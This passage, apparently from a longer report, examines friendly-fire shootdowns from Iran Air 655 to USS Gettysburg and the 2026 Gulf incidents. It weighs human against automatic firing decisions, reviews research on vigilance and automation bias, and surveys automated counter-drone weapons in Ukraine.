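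## Wrongful shootdowns in which a person chose to fire

The Army makes Patriot crews engage aircraft manually because it expects a person to notice when the computer is wrong. But people have also shot down friendly and civilian aircraft when they made the firing decision themselves. Two such shootdowns, in 1988 and 2020, destroyed airliners and killed 466 people. In three more incidents between December 2024 and December 2026, the United States lost five jets, though every crew survived.

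### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai. The Airbus was flying a scheduled service from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

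The computers on Vincennes, an Aegis ship, held the right data. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and speeding up.

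The false identity seems to have come from a single reading, when one operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the operator had probably left the IFF equipment querying the area around the airfield, and a military aircraft on the ground had answered.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have also pointed to a change in the airliner's track number. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers, the computers kept one, and the network then gave the other to an aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who looked up the dropped number could have received the wrong aircraft's altitude.

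Fogarty's investigators put more weight on stress and expectation. Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark the year before, intelligence reports had warned of Iranian attacks around the Fourth of July, and the gunboat fight was still going on. The investigators concluded that the crew might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. They also found that Rogers had acted prudently given what the crew reported.

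Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. That was long enough to check one track, although he also had to attend to the gunboats. The ship radioed warnings, but most were on a military frequency the airliner could not receive, and the others did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

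### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had left its airspace open to airliners.

The crew was operating a Tor, a Russian-made short-range missile system mounted on a vehicle. According to Iran's official accident report, published in 2021, soldiers had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. The screen therefore showed an airliner climbing away from the airport as an object approaching Tehran. The operator took it for a cruise missile and reported it to a command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the centre's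 approval, which the rules required, and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

The launcher did not enforce the approval rule, which depended on a working radio link and on the operator's willingness to wait. If Iran's account is right, automatic fire would have been no safer, because the computer would have used the same false bearing.

That account comes from the Iranian government, whose forces fired, and both Canada and Ukraine complained that it offered too little evidence. Canada's forensic team found no evidence that Iranian officials had planned the shootdown, but held Iran responsible for the failures that led to it.

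### USS Gettysburg

At about 23:25 GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The crew of the second jet accelerated and saw the other missile's motor burn out before it passed behind them. It missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' report on the Navy investigation, which the Navy released in redacted form in December 2025.

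That evening the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the cruiser's crew expected. The carrier and its escorts spent several hours defending themselves. When the crew of the first jet saw the cruiser launch a missile, they assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for.

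The cruiser's screens labelled the jets "unknown". The team in the combat information centre, where a warship's crew tracks aircraft and controls weapons, believed that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. But the first jet was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet as it prepared to land, according to Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who analysed the redacted report. The subsonic missile in the earlier calculations flies about twice as fast, and sea-skimming missiles fly much lower. The investigation found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the jets were friendly, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

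Most of the equipment that might have shown the crew their mistake was faulty or partly switched off. The cruiser's IFF had averaged 11 faults a day in the previous week. It failed and restarted five times in the last five hours, and Shukla notes that nobody reported these failures up the chain of command. Link 16, the data network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. The team in the combat information centre had just taken over and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

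Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole strike group (the carrier and its escorts), but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. Nobody from the cruiser helped plan the attack on Yemen, and Shukla writes that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

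The admiral's staff aboard the carrier could have stopped the engagement. The strike group operated under "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act unless a superior objects. Gettysburg announced over the radio that it was firing, and launched the second missile about 40 seconds after the first. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the staff's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation found the admiral should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet.

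Under command by negation, the admiral's staff supervised the captain much as a crew on the loop supervises an automatic weapon. The captain could fire without their approval, so to prevent a wrongful shot they had to notice the mistake and object. They had 40 seconds to stop the captain from firing on the second jet.

Investigators still thought that people could have prevented the shootdown. They found that sailors on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to do so but did not speak up forcefully enough. They blamed the captain most, and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group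 investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, weak backup aboard the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but leaves out the faulty equipment, which clearly mattered. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

Before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer writes that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any launch and blocks the shot if the target gives the right military answer, but that software faults on Gettysburg left some IFF messages stuck in the computer. By his account, one operator had received a friendly answer from the jet earlier, but the ship lost track of the jet while the helicopter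 landed and then labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but that message also got stuck. Official findings confirm the IFF trouble, but the details about individual operators come from Eyer's unnamed sources.

If Eyer is right, the same software fault disabled an automatic safeguard and misled the people who were supposed to back it up.

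### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Much less is known about the two incidents in the war with Iran. At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the American command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

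Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, although the phrase "air defences" suggests missiles fired from the ground. TWZ (2026) could not confirm the report, but said the damage to one jet and the survival of every crew were consistent with small air-to-air missiles fired from behind. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes a second report, in which unnamed people also blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The two reports may share sources, and Janes called the Journal's version uncorroborated.

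A video appears to show the F/A-18 attacking at close range, so its pilot might have been able to recognise the F-15s by sight. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) could not authenticate the video. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have explained publicly who fired or why.

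On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later Central Command said its preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched drones and missiles towards ships and American forces. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet. The Pentagon announced the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

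The full investigation is still open. Slayton (2026) points out in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it remains unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16. Central Command has not said what kind of aircraft fired or what its crew saw. A pilot probably made the decision, but the official statement does not rule out a drone.

| Incident | Who chose to fire | What the equipment showed | What that person believed | Attack |
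|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship's captain | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter was diving at the ship | Gunboat fight under way |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The launcher's operator | An object approaching Tehran, because of a false bearing | A cruise missile was coming | Expected |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's captain | "Unknown" tracks, with faulty IFF | Cruise missiles were coming | Hours of drone and missile attacks |
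| Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a fighter pilot | Not public | Not public | Under way |
| Hormuz, 2026 | Probably the crew of another US aircraft | Not public | Not public | Drone and missile launches beforehand |

In the three incidents with published investigations, the person who fired had few enough tracks for one person to judge. Rogers and the Tor operator each fired at one aircraft, and Gettysburg's captain fired at two. The danger came from expecting an attack, which made an ambiguous track look hostile. That expectation can also lead to several shots. The Tor operator fired again after half a minute, Gettysburg fired again after 40 seconds, and the Kuwaiti pilot, if the reports are right, fired at three jets in succession.

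### Would automatic fire have done better?

These cases can be read as evidence that automatic fire may be no worse than a human decision to fire, since people under attack also make terrible mistakes. Iran Air 655 is the best evidence for this, because the ship's computers had the correct altitude, speed and civilian code while the crew believed the plane was a diving fighter.

The Navy's sample rule for automatic fire sets a minimum speed of 500 knots. Iran Air 655 was flying at about 380 knots and the jet that Gettysburg destroyed at 300, so a computer following the rule would not have fired on either.

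But officers wrote that rule to stop fast missiles. A Shahed drone flies at about 100 knots, so a ship would need another rule to fire at drones automatically. If that rule lowered the minimum speed to 80 knots, it would cover both aircraft above. A rule limited to objects flying between 80 and 150 knots would exclude them but could include helicopters, light aircraft and jets about to land. Speed distinguishes an airliner from a fast missile much better than it distinguishes slow drones from the other traffic around a carrier or an airport.

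The other reading is that a raid and broken identification equipment make both human and machine decisions worse. The Flight 752 and Gettysburg shootdowns fit this reading better. A computer can't correct a false bearing if all its data depend on that bearing, and it can't act on a friendly IFF reply that never reaches it. A rule that happened to exclude slow jets would have saved the one Gettysburg hit, but a faster jet with the same IFF problem might have met every condition for firing.

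A little algebra shows when human approval helps. Let m be the chance that the computer wrongly selects a friendly aircraft as a target, and h the chance that a person then approves the shot. Let g be the chance that a person decides to fire at a friendly aircraft that the computer has not selected. With automatic fire, the chance of a wrongful shot is m. With a person in charge, it is

mh + (1 − m)g

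Suppose the computer wrongly selects one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and people catch half of these errors. If people add no errors of their own, requiring their approval cuts wrongful shots to 0.5 in 10,000. If they also wrongly fire on one friendly aircraft in 10,000, the total rises to about 1.5 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 under automatic fire.

A person can add wrongful shots, as Rogers did, only if they can choose targets themselves as well as approve or reject the computer's. A person who can only approve or reject may still let a real missile through by rejecting it as a target. Fear of an attack raises both h and g. Faulty identification raises m, and probably h and g too, since the person sees the same bad data. Human approval therefore protects friendly aircraft best when the person has a separate source of information, such as a flight plan or a working radio link to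 the carrier.

By contrast, the IFF block that Eyer describes lets the computer veto a person's mistaken decision to fire. In principle, a ship can require a person and the computer to agree before it fires. This requirement would have helped Iran Air 655 if the computer had treated a civilian code and a steady climb as reasons not to fire. But a stricter requirement also gives an enemy more ways to stop the ship from firing, such as imitating a civilian code.

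### Why the cases do not give error rates

Including the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, there are seven incidents. People seem to have chosen to fire in six of them, counting the Tornado. The seventh, the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, was automatic, according to Hawley. The six-to-one ratio does not measure how dangerous people are relative to automatic fire.

Calculating error rates for these weapons requires knowing how many friendly aircraft passed through the defences while crews were approving each shot, and how many passed while the weapons could fire by themselves. Armed forces do not publish either number, and they rarely report the times when a crew correctly held its fire.

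Crews also use manual and automatic control in different conditions. The Army's rule for aircraft, for example, is manual fire. People therefore make most of the firing decisions where friendly aircraft and airliners are flying, so they would probably be responsible for most wrongful shootdowns even if they judged each track better than a computer.

The count is uncertain. The Kuwait shootdowns are one incident if one pilot made one mistake, but three if each aircraft is counted separately. If the Center for Naval Analyses is right that a person approved the shot at the F/A-18 in 2003, the list contains no automatic shootdowns. The seven are also not a random sample, since they include only incidents that became public.

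Even a fair comparison would need far more cases. If equal numbers of friendly aircraft had flown under each kind of control, and the two were equally safe, chance alone would still produce a split of six to one or worse, in either direction, about one time in eight.

Suppose one kind of control causes wrongful shootdowns at a rate of one in 20,000 friendly flights, the rate in Iraq in 2003, and the other kind causes them half as often. Researchers would need about 900,000 friendly flights under each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is more than 20 times as many flights as coalition aircraft made in that whole war.

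Simulators could provide more cases to compare, and would remove the difference in conditions, by giving the same recorded tracks to crews and to automatic firing rules. But a crew in a simulator knows that no missile can kill them, and fear of a real attack played a large part in the shootdown of Iran Air 655.

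## What happens to people who monitor an automatic system

When a crew switches a weapon from semi-automatic to automatic mode, its job changes from approving each shot to watching for the rare one it should stop. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, so a crew can lose most of its influence over the weapon while still sitting at the console.

### Watching for rare mistakes

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a pointer move in steps round a plain dial and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that the sessions lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive without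 making mistakes.

Later researchers found the same decline in much shorter sessions. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, reports that people miss more signals as time passes. In one experiment it describes, their reactions also slowed over 40 to 50 minutes. Some of the laboratory tests had about 30 signals an hour, while a Patriot crew may wait weeks for the system to make a mistake that matters. Major General Vane, who asked for the Army study of the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

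A reliable machine adds to the problem because people check it less, which psychologists call complacency. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people detected failures in an automated system very efficiently when this was their only task, however reliable the automation was. They became complacent when they had other work to do at the same time. An air defence crew always has other work, and Hawley notes that automation often gives operators more indicators to watch while leaving them less to do.

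### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

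People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. But their rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so taking advice could do little harm to their accuracy.

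Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Except for the practice scores, the figures in the table come from the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
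|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this, because cadets differ from other people in many ways and the public answered three years earlier.

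Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people reject good AI advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is less convincing because the number of rounds they counted suggests that they included people who agreed with the AI from the start and so had no reason to switch.

The experiment tested only errors of commission, and its design probably made people look more independent than an air defence crew would be. Participants gave their own answer first and kept it unless they chose to change it. A Patriot crew in automatic mode sees the computer's label first, and the battery fires unless the crew intervenes. Reluctance to change an answer protected cadets from bad advice, but it could stop a crew from overruling a mistaken decision to fire.

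*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite of automation bias. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged possible strikes with a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI. The gap was largest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

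Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study. People who approve fewer of an AI's recommendations are not necessarily catching more of its mistakes, since they can distrust good advice as well as bad. These participants were also deciding whether to attack, so the cautious choice was to hold fire. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its ship may think firing is the cautious choice.

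### Losing the picture, the skill and the time

A supervisor who notices something odd still has to work out what is going on. A crew that identifies each track itself learns where the aircraft came from, how it has moved and what other units have said about it, but one that leaves this to the computer may know only the current label. Hawley writes that operators who no longer control a system directly are slower to notice a problem and take longer to regain control.

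People who monitor an automatic system also get less practice. Hawley points to airline pilots who relied too much on automatic flight controls and lost some of their basic flying skill. Yet supervising an automatic weapon can demand more knowledge than operating a manual one, because the supervisor must understand how the computer makes decisions to recognise a bad decision.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite estimates that expertise in a complex activity takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice. These are general estimates, not measurements of Patriot crews. A soldier who practised for 20 hours a week would need almost five years to reach the lower figure, and Patriot soldiers often change jobs much sooner.

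Supervisors who have lost awareness also need time to regain it. Suppose a supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge a track they have been following, and another 15 seconds to catch up if they haven't been following it. In the earlier examples, people had 60 seconds to decide about a subsonic missile and 13 seconds to decide about a supersonic one. Either supervisor could judge the subsonic missile in time, but only the one who had been following the track could judge the supersonic one. In automatic mode, both may have less time, because the weapon can fire as soon as it is ready.

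### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from the design writer Donald Norman to describe a machine that makes too many mistakes to run alone and a supervisor who is badly placed to correct them. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because designers automate a task thinking a machine will do it better than a person, and then expect a person to recognise when the machine is wrong.

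As in the previous section, the chance of a wrongful shot is the computer's error rate, m, multiplied by h, the share of those errors that the crew lets through. The table uses invented numbers for a case in which engineers improve the computer and the crew then checks it less.

| Computer | Wrong selections per 10,000 friendly aircraft | Errors the crew stops | Wrongful shots per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
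| Original | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Slightly improved | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |
| Greatly improved | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

If a crew relaxes too much when its computer gets slightly better, the weapon can become more dangerous. A large improvement in the computer makes the weapon safer even if the crew hardly checks it. The Army did not know how much its Patriot crews contributed. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army had assumed crews could make up for the computer's known misclassifications but had never tested this.

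If a crew stops none of the errors, h is 1 and the chance of a wrongful shot is m, the same as if nobody were there. A poorly trained crew in effect makes a supervised weapon fully automatic. Supervisors add judgement only if they are more likely to stop a bad shot than a good one, so a crew that stops shots at random adds none.

Hawley's claim is too strong as a general rule, because some Patriot crews in 2003 recognised false missiles and held their fire. The claim fits best when the situation differs from anything the crew has practised.

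### Formal and actual control

When a military formally removes human approval, someone usually makes a decision that can be identified and reversed, such as a commander's order to select automatic mode. Operators can also lose control gradually, perhaps without anyone making such a decision. Hawley describes the Patriot operator's job changing "by degrees" over 25 years as developers added automation, while the Army kept training and testing crews much as it had for manual systems.

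This loss can also happen in semi-automatic mode if the person approves whatever the computer proposes. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes a similar point about software that ranks targets. A person formally authorises the attack, but the software has already shaped the choice by selecting what that person sees.

For years the Pentagon required "positive human control" of automated air defences without clearly defining it. Hawley writes that officials and developers thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station met the requirement. Hawley and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a crew has control only if its decision to fire results from conscious problem solving.

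An inspector can check formal control by reading the rules and seeing who has to press the button. Actual control is harder to check, but testers could insert misidentified aircraft into realistic exercises without warning the crew, then count how many wrongful shots the crew stops and how many real missiles it lets through.

### Training

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's laboratory and the Army's air defence school tried a different training method with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Expert instructors had them practise particular skills repeatedly instead of running through fixed drills. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the results as positive but gives no error rates. Patriot units could later acquire more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

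The US Navy reached similar conclusions about Aegis after the Vincennes shootdown. According to Hawley and colleagues, more than ten years of research convinced the Navy that crews had to train as teams and practise adapting to unfamiliar situations. The agreement between the services is encouraging, but neither account gives the number of wrongful shots that better training would prevent.

The Defense Science Board wanted training exercises to include surprises. Hawley and colleagues agree, but warn that recreating the errors of 2003 would not be enough, because the next war will produce different ones. Too many false tracks could also teach crews to distrust the computer, which would be dangerous in a heavy missile attack.

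### Rotation and breaks

In one experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, people's reactions slowed as they watched, and an interruption after 40 minutes sped them up. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency. A Patriot crew could do this in quiet periods by identifying tracks itself.

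A commander could also assign one soldier only to look for the computer's mistakes, since Parasuraman and colleagues found that people did this well when they had nothing else to do. Mackworth's results suggest that this soldier would need frequent relief. But changing the watch is also risky, because the new crew may not know what the old one knew. On USS Gettysburg, the team that had just taken over did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning.

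### Displays that show uncertainty

People respond to information about how far to trust a machine, but this does not always improve their decisions. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The similar members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of how the adviser was described, so the cadets' response shows only that they paid attention to the description.

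In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made people about as willing to rely on the AI as on human officers. That reliance helps only if the AI is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

A display also can't show uncertainty the computer hasn't calculated. The Tornado shot down in 2003 met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence score might have been high. Crews may ignore a display that warns of uncertainty too often. *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common reason people stop using automated aids, and the operator on USS Stark had switched off an alarm because it sounded too often.

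### More chances to intervene

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which lets the computer prepare an engagement but requires the crew's consent before the battery fires. It replaced the risky practice of putting launchers on standby. In a 2011 article, Hawley presents it as an improvement but gives no figures for the errors it has prevented.

Several checks could work much better than one if they were independent. If a crew had three chances to stop a wrongful shot and a 50% chance of catching the error each time, it would miss only one error in eight. But if the crew looks at the same wrong label each time, it will probably make the same mistake each time. Three checks of five seconds each would also take 15 seconds, which is too long for the supersonic missile in the earlier example, so a crew facing such missiles may have time for only one.

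## Automation in defence against cheap drones since 2022

Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot had automatic modes long before anyone attacked with thousands of cheap drones. The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf are therefore the first good test of whether cheap weapons also lead militaries to remove people from firing decisions. So far, defenders have automated detection, tracking and aiming much more than the decision to fire.

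### How many drones attack and how many get through

In September and October 2022, Ukraine shot down about 220 Shahed drones (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*). In October 2026 alone, Russia launched 6,473, about 209 a day, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, 2026).

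Russia also sends other attack drones and decoys. It sent 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or 7,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, put the total for October 2025 at roughly 5,300 and estimated that 40% were decoys. On one night that month, Russia launched 653 drones and 52 missiles.

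Many of the newer drones have jet engines. Ukraine stopped 89% of propeller-driven Shaheds in October 2026 but only 66% of jet-powered ones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted 2,688 jet drones that month. At a 66% interception rate, that means Russia launched about 4,000 of them, more than 60% of all the Shaheds it launched that month. In August, Ukraine intercepted only 1,460 jet drones, according to the ministry's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026). All these interception figures come from one side in the war, and outsiders can't fully check them.

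Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the United Arab Emirates tracked 689 Iranian drones in the opening days of the 2026 war and intercepted 645 (94%). That rate is higher than Ukraine's, but the Emirates used up scarce interceptors quickly and had to sustain it for only days, while Ukraine has had to defend itself for years.

### The steps of an interception

A defence that detects a drone early has plenty of time to respond. Ukraine now has a Swedish radar aircraft that can fly at 6,000 metres and track targets 300 to 400 km away. By the horizon formula used earlier, a radar at that height could detect a drone flying at 30 metres from about 340 km, while a radar on a 20-metre mast would first detect it at 41 km. A jet drone flying at 400 km/h would cover the longer distance in 51 minutes and the shorter one in six.

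Ukraine's radars don't cover the whole country, so it also uses networks of smaller sensors. These include microphones that pick up engine noise and can detect drones flying too low for radar. Computers do most of the detection and send each drone's position to crews to show them where to look, which is called cueing.

A person or a system then has to assign each drone to a weapon. *Attrition's new rule* (Khan, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has spoken of "automated command systems" for interceptor drones. But Ukraine also uses fighter jets, missile batteries, gun crews and jammers. In autumn 2026 its defence minister was still discussing whether different missile systems could share one network, so people probably still do much of the assignment.

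American fighters in the Gulf mostly use laser-guided rockets against drones. The jet's radar finds the drone and points a camera pod at it, the crew identify it on the pod's video, and the rocket follows the reflection of the pod's laser beam (Rogoway, 2026, *Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones*). The table compares this process with the two main kinds of automated weapon in Ukraine.

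| Step | Interceptor drone | Gun turret | Fighter with guided rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mostly automatic | Mostly automatic | Mostly automatic |
| Finding the drone on camera | The pilot searches the video | Automatic, from radar data | Automatic, from radar data |
| Identification | The pilot looks at the video | Software separates drones from birds | The crew look at the video |
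| Final approach or aiming | The pilot steers, or the interceptor steers itself | Automatic | The rocket follows the laser |
| Decision to attack | The pilot | Ukrainian rules require a person to verify the target | The crew |

### An interceptor drone that steers itself at the end

Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian volunteer group, makes the Sting, the $2,100 interceptor drone in the earlier price table. A pilot on the ground flies it towards the attacking drone, finds the target on a video link and steers the Sting into it. The pilot does the job of the radar seeker in an expensive missile, which is partly why the Sting is so cheap.

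With automatic final guidance, a small computer on the interceptor steers it through the last part of the flight. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software then finds the same object in each new video frame and keeps the interceptor on a collision course with it. Once the pilot has marked the target, the interceptor no longer needs the video link.

Automation is more useful at higher speeds. Khan writes that the Sting can exceed 315 km/h and reach even the latest jet-powered Shaheds. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) gives the speed of jet drones as around 400 km/h, so a Sting could not catch one from behind. Developers have built faster interceptors, including ZIRKA, which chased down a jet-powered Geran-5 at about 400 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone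 Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026).

The interceptor can also attack from the front. In December 2026, an interceptor equipped with AI shot down a Geran-5 head-on for the first time in Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *ウクライナでＡＩ搭載迎撃用無人機が露軍ジェット式無人機を初めて正面迎撃* (2026). This leaves a pilot very little time to steer. If the camera first shows the target clearly at 500 metres, an interceptor chasing a 400 km/h drone at 450 km/h closes the gap in 36 seconds. A slower interceptor that meets the same drone head-on at 315 km/h closes it in 2.5 seconds, in which a pilot with a slight video delay might manage one or two corrections.

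The success rate of interceptor drones is hard to establish. Wild Hornets claims more than 70% for the Sting, and 80 to 90% in some units. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives rates of up to 95% with help from AI and credits interceptor drones with nearly 30% of aerial kills. But the outlet belongs to a Ukrainian government initiative and doesn't explain how these figures were measured.

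Khan also puts the cost of stopping one Shahed with Stings at about $6,300, the price of three interceptors. If crews need three launches for each kill, only a third of launches succeed. The maker may be counting only flights in which the pilot reached the target, or crews may send spare interceptors to be safe.

Official figures count the drones that interceptors destroy but not the interceptors that miss. Interceptors shot down 9 of the 16 Shaheds destroyed in the 7th Air Assault Corps' area in September 2025, according to the corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps’ Area of Responsibility* (2025). The corps had started using interceptors partly because Shaheds were flying at altitudes of 2 to 3 km, where its mobile gun crews struggled to hit them.

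### A gun turret that aims itself

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun. Radar gives the turret a drone's rough position, and its camera then finds the drone. Software works out the drone's speed and path, allows for the wind and calculates how far ahead to aim. The operator monitors the system and doesn't have to keep the gun on the target.

Aiming by hand is difficult. A machine-gun bullet takes more than a second to travel one kilometre, and a jet drone covers more than 110 metres in that time. A gunner who misjudges the drone's speed by a tenth will therefore miss by more than 11 metres.

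A turret costs around $150,000, and its developers think a city needs 10 to 30 of them. According to UNITED24 (2026), the government's fundraising platform, Kyiv had more than 12 in October 2026, and eight more were on the way to the surrounding region. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat had doubted the turrets could hit jet drones but said their results in combat had convinced him.

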